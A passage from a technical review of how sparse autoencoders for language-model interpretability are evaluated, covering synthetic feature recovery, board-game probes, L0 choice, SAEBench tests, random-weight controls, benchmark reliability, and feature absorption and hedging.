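Even this setting is favourable in one way, because the autoencoder receives the activations in the coordinates in which the features were generated. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) removed this advantage by generating data from 16 features in 8 dimensions and stretching some directions up to 100 times as much as others. A mistake of a given size in the original coordinates then adds 10,000 times as much squared error along the most stretched direction as along the least stretched one. Autoencoders trained on the stretched data had an average similarity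 of 0.50 to the true features, compared with 0.84 for those trained after the stretching was undone.

Removing the stretch doesn't always help, however. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features in the stretched coordinates, removing the stretch lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. In a language model, nobody knows which coordinates are natural.

### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) moved from artificial activations to two small transformers that predict the next move in a game, one for chess and one for Othello. The models are given only lists of moves, not the board, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of the pieces from its activations. This provides a list of properties that the model is known to represent, such as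 "there is a knight on f3". The list has 768 properties for chess, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, and 128 for Othello.

For each game, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers and scored them in two ways.

- **Coverage** finds the single latent with the highest F1 for each property, then averages these F1 scores over all the properties.
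- **Board reconstruction** lets latents work together. It first finds every latent that signals a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games. In 1,000 new games, it predicts that the property holds whenever any of those latents fires, and calculates the F1 of the whole predicted board.

The best scores for each method were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
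|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders found something the models had learned, since the same method recovered almost nothing from a chess model with random weights. They also retained most of the information about the board, but a typical property had no latent dedicated to it.

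Both results are possible if several latents each cover only some of the positions with a given property. For example, three latents might fire only when there is a knight on f3, each in a different third of the positions where there is one. Each would have a precision of 1 and a recall of one-third, so the best F1 would be 0.5, but together they would identify the knight every time. Karvonen and colleagues expected latents of this kind for common configurations of pieces. A latent for a castled king, for example, would identify the squares of both king and rook with high precision but would not fire in many other positions with a king or rook on those squares.

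A low coverage score doesn't prove that the autoencoder learned the wrong units, because researchers chose the properties being tested. The model might represent some configurations as units, in which case a latent for a configuration would be correct but would still score poorly on coverage. The linear probes show only that each square can be read separately, not that the model reads them that way. A low score is a bigger problem for a user who wants to monitor one particular fact, because no single latent would reliably indicate it.

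The scores were also better for autoencoders with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, even though the two sizes were about equal on the older measures, L0 and loss recovered.

Board games are a limited comparison for language because many facts about a board are true at once, so more latents need to be active. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 study of an Othello model, reports that latents fire much more densely than in language models. In the late MLP layers of its 128-dimensional model, L0 was close to 128, so the activations were hardly sparse.

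### Why too low an L0 gives the wrong latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an autoencoder whose L0 is below it learns the wrong directions. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice, where a lower value gives shorter descriptions and a higher one gives better fidelity.

An example with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1 when present, shows why. Suppose each feature appears alone in 20% of activations, both appear in 30%, and neither appears in the remaining 30%. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per activation.

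- With the correct dictionary, it reconstructs a lone feature perfectly. When both are present it can describe only one, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.
- Now turn the first latent so that it points halfway between the features. It reconstructs both together perfectly. When the first feature is alone, the error is 0.5, and the second latent still handles the second feature. The average error is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

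Training therefore favors the mixed latent. If the autoencoder could use two latents at once, the correct dictionary would have no error, and training would no longer favor mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for two features. They also show that the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

Their experiments show the same effect with more features. In one, an average of two out of five perpendicular features were present at a time, and the first tended to appear with each of the others. The autoencoder learned all five exactly at an L0 of 2, but at 1.8 the latents for the other four each included a bit of the first feature. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents included a negative amount of it. The latents didn't mix features that were uncorrelated.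 Negative correlations are very common in language, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

In a test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, setting L0 too low did more harm than setting it too high. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, yet the trained autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88. On a plot of fidelity against L0, the true dictionary would thus rank below a wrong one, which undermines this usual way of comparing designs at low L0.

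Setting L0 correctly does not guarantee recovery, because too low an L0 is only one of several causes of wrong latents. Korznikov and colleagues set L0 to the true value and made the features independent, but three of the four designs still failed. Their 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions were much harder to separate than the 50 features in the main experiment, which were perpendicular.

The correct L0 for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked in the dictionary itself for signs that latents were mixing features. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, because latents that contain pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

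Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As L0 fell below about 200, the average similarity rose sharply in both models. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify a concept, also worked best near 200. Two quite different measures agree, which is decent evidence that much lower values do harm. The evidence for 200 in particular is weaker, because in one Gemma layer the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the similarity measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low. They also found signs that at an L0 of 750 some latents fired too often and others too rarely, so a single correct value may not exist for a whole dictionary.

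Many published autoencoders have an L0 well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that values under 100 are very common on Neuronpedia, and so are ten of the thirteen values for open autoencoders in the earlier table of fidelity scores. These ten aren't necessarily all wrong, since the right L0 depends on the model, the layer and the width. A narrower dictionary contains fewer of the features present, so it needs a lower L0. But if larger models have at least as many active features as the small ones tested, an autoencoder that uses about 32 latents per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, as in Llama Scope, probably has many mixed latents.

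Raising the L0 afterwards may not repair such a dictionary. In the test with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started some autoencoders at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11 during training, but many latents were still wrong at the end. Autoencoders that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. This suggests that developers who are unsure of the right L0 should start too high rather than too low.

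## Whether the standard tests can tell learned features from random ones

Researchers don't know the true features of real language models, so they have to compare autoencoders on indirect tests. In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues brought together eight such tests in *SAEBench* and ran them on more than 200 autoencoders.

A good score on a standard test is evidence that an autoencoder has learned features only if one with no learned features would score badly. Two groups have used random controls to check whether it would, and a later audit measured how reliable the tests are.

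### The eight tests

Two of the tests are loss recovered and a detection score for interpretability, which earlier sections describe. The other six start from concepts that researchers chose and labelled.

- **Sparse probing** tests whether one or a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as French text or a positive review. Researchers pick the k latents whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a linear probe on those alone.
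- **Absorption** looks for unexplained gaps in when a latent fires, such as a latent for words starting with S that misses some of them. The next section covers this problem.
- **Unlearning** sets latents associated with biology to negative values whenever they fire. The score is high if the model then fails questions about hazardous biology but still answers questions on other subjects.
- **RAVEL** tests whether researchers can edit one fact without disturbing others. They encode "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and put the decoded result back into the model. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The score averages "cause", which measures whether the target fact changed, and "isolation", which measures whether the others stayed the same.
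- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe that has learned a false shortcut, because in its training data a person's profession and gender always went together. Researchers set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 90%, and the repaired one 75%, the score is 0.5.
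- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. Researchers set to zero the N latents that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the others, so drops of 20 and 4 percentage points give 0.16.

SCR and TPP are new versions of an older method. Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero in these tests because strengthening a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread across many of them. Setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if the researchers have found every latent that carries it.

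The autoencoders came in seven designs and three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. On Gemma 2 2B, the designs with the best fidelity often did not score best on other tests. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and then Matryoshka. But in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight tests (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). It led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR.

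Larger dictionaries recovered more loss and had more interpretable latents, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and barely worsened on absorption, plausibly because their small inner groups keep broad concepts whole, while other designs split them among more and more latents.

Matryoshka was often no better than other designs at an L0 above 200, and it had no advantage on SCR in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work. The designs differed only slightly on sparse probing, although all of them beat a probe on a single residual stream coordinate, which was right about 65% of the time in Gemma 2 2B.

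All of these comparisons rank one trained autoencoder against another, so they can't show how much of a score comes from features the model has learned.

### Language models with random weights

One way to find out is to apply the method to a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension on five versions of each model:

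- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the start of its training, before any learning;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (a token's embedding is the vector that enters the first layer);
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

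A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used them to try to identify correctly highlighted passages, a test called fuzzing. Heap and colleagues scored it by the probability that it ranked a correct passage above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The three versions with random weights scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Explained variance followed the same broad pattern. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without a reconstruction.

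The latents nevertheless differed in kind. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 12 fired on the word "small". In the model before training, others fired on "trainers", "papers" and "Fest". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the share p of a latent's total strength that falls on each token of the vocabulary, then the entropy of those shares:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

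With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had many latents that fired on varied tokens and still matched their descriptions.

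Random models can produce tidy latents because text is already sparse before any layer processes it. The first layer of a Pythia model receives one embedding out of about 50,000, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. That is a sum of directions with exactly one active, and a sufficiently wide autoencoder could give every token its own latent. Random layers need not destroy this structure. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

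Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse strengths stay the same. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can add sparsity. After they passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, autoencoders reconstructed the outputs more accurately than the original vectors at the same sparsity. They left open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in a random transformer.

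*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, first released in January 2025, concluded that many latents probably reflect the statistics of the text and the model's architecture rather than learned computation, and suggested that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. The later, retitled version claims only that a high average interpretability score doesn't prove that they find something extra.

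The later conclusion fits the evidence better. A latent for the word "small" should score high because people can predict when it fires, but that score is not evidence about what the model has learned. A test based on something the model must compute can distinguish learned features from random ones. In the chess experiment described earlier, autoencoders recovered almost nothing about the board from a model with random weights.

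The average score was also insensitive to autoencoder quality. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and k = 4. These had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered, but about the same interpretability scores.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They trained on 500 million tokens of activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three kinds of control.

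- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' decoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent fires and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change. Training can adjust the threshold at which latents fire and the directions they contribute.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder trains freely.

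The idea for the soft-frozen control came from watching a JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of training it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely changed. So an autoencoder may do well mainly by making small adjustments to random directions.

The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Editing is the RAVEL score.

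| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues tested each latent on 50 passages where it fires and 50 where it doesn't. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

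The abstract states that the controls "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single control matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 behind on probing with one latent and 0.13 behind with five, while the frozen decoder was far behind on editing. Fully frozen decoders also reconstructed poorly in the JumpReLU design, explaining 0.58 of the variance against 0.85.

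Even the frozen decoder's directions contained some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tended to point where activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, and the single-latent probing score fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

Significance tests also provide evidence against a general match. Across the layers, models and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds each, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two autoencoders perform equally well.

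The editing scores at the other two layers are weak evidence either way. Fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama, and every control scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One Llama control failed to train, explained none of the variance, and had probes that did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. This may be because RAVEL averages a cause score and an isolation score, so an edit that changes nothing gets 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, for a score of 0.5. The controls come close to the trained autoencoders at these layers because even the trained ones barely beat an edit with no effect.

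Frozen versions of TopK were also competitive with the fully trained one on the standard tests, so Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead in the artificial tests to the artificial data. But if the standard tests can't detect whether an autoencoder has recovered features, they also can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

### How much the controls could learn

The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest matches, so much depends on how random it really is. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction r and turns as far as the limit allows. Its new direction is

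d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to r. The weights are 0.8 and 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. If it chooses a direction close to a feature, the latent ends up with a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the learned part can be nearly 30 times as large as chance alignment.

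Korznikov and colleagues defend the control with a different calculation. They show that the probability that any starting direction is within 0.8 of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, so the soft-frozen latents almost certainly can't match an arbitrary feature exactly. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a partial match, which may be enough for these tests.

They also tightened the limit, which gives a more direct check. The fourth-to-last column in the table below shows the greatest length the learned part can have. All rows use BatchTopK at layer 12 with uniformly random starting directions.

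| Required similarity to start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | no limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing change little between 0.80 and 0.95. But in the last row, removing the final 0.31 of learned direction lowers explained variance by 0.26 and the editing score by 0.12, more than all the earlier tightening combined. Even a small learned part evidently contributes a lot to fidelity and editing.

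Despite this objection, the soft-frozen autoencoder's good scores are still a warning about the tests if researchers interpret latents one at a time, as they usually do. A single latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature can explain at most 0.6², or 36%, of that feature's contribution. The autoencoder explains 79% of the variance overall, so it must combine latents that individually match features poorly.

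In probing, by contrast, the fully frozen decoder does slightly better than the soft-frozen ones. This makes sense because probing uses only the latents' activation strengths, which come from the encoder. The interpretability score also depends only on when latents fire, so both tests still measure a fully trained encoder even when the decoder is randomised.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrates this with two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents. One keeps the original encoder but has a shuffled decoder, so each latent fires as before but contributes another latent's direction. The other has random weights throughout and a threshold set to keep the same L0.

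| Test | Original | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on more datasets, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction, but the first three tests don't detect it. Randomising everything lowers all six scores. The interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get on SAEBench by always answering that the latent is silent. The drop in TPP is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original score, so that result is less certain.

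The frozen encoder is therefore the best control for testing probing and interpretability, and it scored clearly worse than a trained autoencoder on both. Its five-latent probing score of 0.73 is close to the 0.74 of Chanin's fully random autoencoder, as expected if only the encoder matters. Its single-latent score of 0.64 is about the same as a probe's score on one coordinate of the residual stream. Probing can therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but a score of 0.74 on its own could easily be mistaken for modest success.

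These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues, whose autoencoders had fully trained encoders. An encoder trained on a random model learns real regularities, mostly about which token is present. Such regularities raise the interpretability score whether they come from the text or from the model's training.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that a trained encoder may mainly learn to choose useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but don't claim to have confirmed this. They did not test related tools such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. For new designs, they recommend training all three controls alongside the candidate, repeating with several seeds, and judging the gap between the candidate and the controls separately on each test.

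### How reliable the tests are

A test that rejects random autoencoders can still be a poor way to compare two trained ones. Chanin's May 2026 audit examined this for six SAEBench scores: RAVEL, SCR, TPP, interpretability, and two versions of sparse probing. The original version of sparse probing uses 5 datasets. The newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each probe by cross-validation, choosing its settings on held-out parts of the training data.

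Chanin first measured the noise in each test by running it five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders tested once each must differ by at least about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
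|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 10 latents, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is larger than the score itself. On single-latent probing, the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 and the frozen decoder 0.69, a gap that would also be too small to establish from one run of each. The two may appear to match partly because the test is imprecise.

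Next, Chanin tracked four autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B over 1.5 billion tokens of training, assuming that scores on a good test should rise with training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, RAVEL and interpretability improved, but TPP scores fell for all four autoencoders when 50 or more latents were removed. SCR scores with 10 latents, the standard setting, fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

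A falling score doesn't by itself prove that a test is faulty. These autoencoders had an L0 of 50 or 100, and if that is too low for the layer, longer training could mix features together and make the latents worse. But scores on the other tests improved over the same period, and SCR and TPP also did badly where the right answer was known.

That check used artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, described in the last section. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on them and compared each test's ranking of the autoencoders with their ranking by MCC, which measures how well the latents' directions match the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

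- **Sparse probing** had correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 with one latent. With 16 latents, they were 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations such as "feature A or feature B".
- **TPP** had a correlation of −0.03 with 10 latents, although this rose to 0.60 with 500.
- **SCR** had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, so at the higher setting better autoencoders tended to score worse.

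Even at SCR's better setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin had built from the true features. When he changed how often the artificial features fired or how much their strengths varied, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so the exact values are uncertain.

Probing with 16 latents also couldn't identify the best dictionary, because nearly every autoencoder classified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This check could not include interpretability or RAVEL, because interpretability requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model.

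Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, and found sae-probes the most reliable of the six tests. Its scores were among the least noisy and improved with training, and it best separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka autoencoders. But it often could not reliably detect smaller differences. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by more than chance could plausibly explain. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL. On several of the remaining scores, each seed had a different best variant, so a researcher who trained each variant only once could easily mistake luck for a better design.

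The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka, since SCR and TPP were two of the five tests on which it came first. A third, the original sparse probing test, gave the designs nearly the same scores. The remaining evidence comes from RAVEL, which passed the audit's checks for noise and improvement with training, and absorption, which Chanin did not audit because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality.

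## Whether one latent captures one whole concept

Absorption is one of three ways a dictionary can fail to give each concept its own latent, and Matryoshka autoencoders still do best at avoiding it. A language model might have a broad feature for punctuation and narrower ones for commas, full stops and question marks.

- **Splitting.** A small dictionary has one latent for punctuation. A wider one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation as a whole.
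- **Absorption.** The wider dictionary keeps a latent that seems to stand for punctuation, but it doesn't fire on commas. Only the comma latent fires there.
- **Hedging.** The dictionary is too narrow to have a comma latent, so the direction of its punctuation latent includes a bit of the comma feature.

Scores that cover only passages where a latent fires, such as those from Anthropic's specificity rubric, can't reveal absorption.

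### The latent that misses "short"

The first letter of a word is a convenient test concept because the right answer is always known and the model can report it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the residual stream at that word, then looked for the Gemma Scope latent most similar to each probe. No autoencoder's latents classified letters as well as the probes did.

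One autoencoder for layer 3, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that looks like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead. Its direction has a similarity of 0.12 to the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

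To find out whether the model uses that component, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the latent before setting it to zero. So for this word, the information that it starts with S reached the model's answer through the "short" latent.

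### Why training rewards the gap

Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and "short", each with strength 1 when present. The activation for "short" is f₁ + f₂. The activation for another word starting with S, such as "sand", contains f₁ but not f₂. The table compares two autoencoders that both reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
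| Encoder weights, S latent | f₁ | f₁ − f₂ |
| Encoder weights, "short" latent | f₂ | √2 · f₂ |
| Decoder direction, S latent | f₁ | f₁ |
| Decoder direction, "short" latent | f₂ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Strengths on "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "short" (with λ = 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption therefore costs less under an L1 penalty. Under TopK it frees one of the k places for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere in the activation. The pressure also applies to partial absorption. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the S direction, the penalty is

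(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove a version of this result for L1, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, cover both L1 and TopK.

Trained autoencoders behave as the calculation predicts. With four perpendicular features that appeared independently, an autoencoder learned all four exactly. When one feature could appear only together with a second, broader feature, the broader feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present.

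Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy, and it can weaken a latent without switching it off. When the narrower feature appeared without the broader one 5% of the time, the broader feature's latent still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

### How common absorption is

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues counted a case of absorption when the probe correctly identified a word's first letter, none of the letter's main latents fired, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. That latent also had to point at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words whose first letter the probe correctly identified.

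They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in dictionaries with 65K latents than with 16K, and higher at low L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern by layer.

These rates are probably underestimates, because the count leaves out weakened latents and cases where several latents share the absorption. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues instead measured how much of the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, which works at every layer. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 on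 SAEBench's test for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes latents fire more often on tokens outside the concept. In Gemma Scope, the letter latents of low-L0 autoencoders had high precision and low recall, and those of high-L0 autoencoders had the reverse. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though for rare letters such as Z it was highest at the lowest L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that sparse probing worked best at a much higher L0, around 200. The best L0 may therefore differ between concepts in the same dictionary.

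First letters may also be an unusually severe case, because few other concepts have such a rigid hierarchy. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and wide dictionaries contain many single-word latents that can absorb the letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

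Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. Suppose a broad feature appears alone in 20% of activations and together with a narrower one in 5%, and the autoencoder has only one latent.

- If the latent points along the broad feature, it misses the narrower one completely. The squared error is 1 in 5% of cases, or 0.050 on average.
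- If it tilts about 13 degrees towards the narrower feature, it reconstructs the broad feature slightly worse when that appears alone, but does better when both are present. The average error falls to 0.038.

In the corresponding experiment, the trained latent tilted by about this much. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often. The narrower feature never appears without the broad one. If two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the feature that lacked its own latent. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature learned both correctly when they were merely correlated.

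Setting L0 too low can cause mixing that resembles hedging, but hedging comes from having too few latents in the dictionary, not too few active at once.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also trained an unextended copy on the same tokens. If the old latents had contained pieces of missing features, those pieces should move to the new latents, and the old latents' decoder directions should shift accordingly. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent fired on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest piece had fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files.

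For Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe at dictionary widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as width grew, but at 65,536, the largest width tested, it was still above the level expected from chance. So neither narrowing nor widening a dictionary avoids both faults.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

A wider dictionary could contain new concepts or just finer versions of old ones. Leask and colleagues distinguished the two by stitching, or moving latents from a wide autoencoder into a narrower one for the same layer. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope.

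Adding a latent unlike any in the narrower GPT-2 dictionary usually reduced the reconstruction error, but adding one whose direction had a similarity above about 0.7 to an existing latent usually increased it, because the reconstruction then included the same content twice. Leask and colleagues therefore replaced existing latents with their similar counterparts instead of keeping both. They went step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the new latents and then swapping the similar ones, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

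Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder's error was 2.70 where this latent didn't fire and 3.29 where it did. The larger autoencoder's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary had evidently left out some content, so splitting can't fully explain what extra width does.

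Some of the similar latents each matched several latents in the narrower dictionary. We would expect this if the wider dictionary had merged separate concepts, as in the "blue square" example from the first section. Researchers call such merging composition.

### A second autoencoder trained on the first

Leask and colleagues studied how latents are composed by training a second autoencoder, or meta-SAE, to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction.

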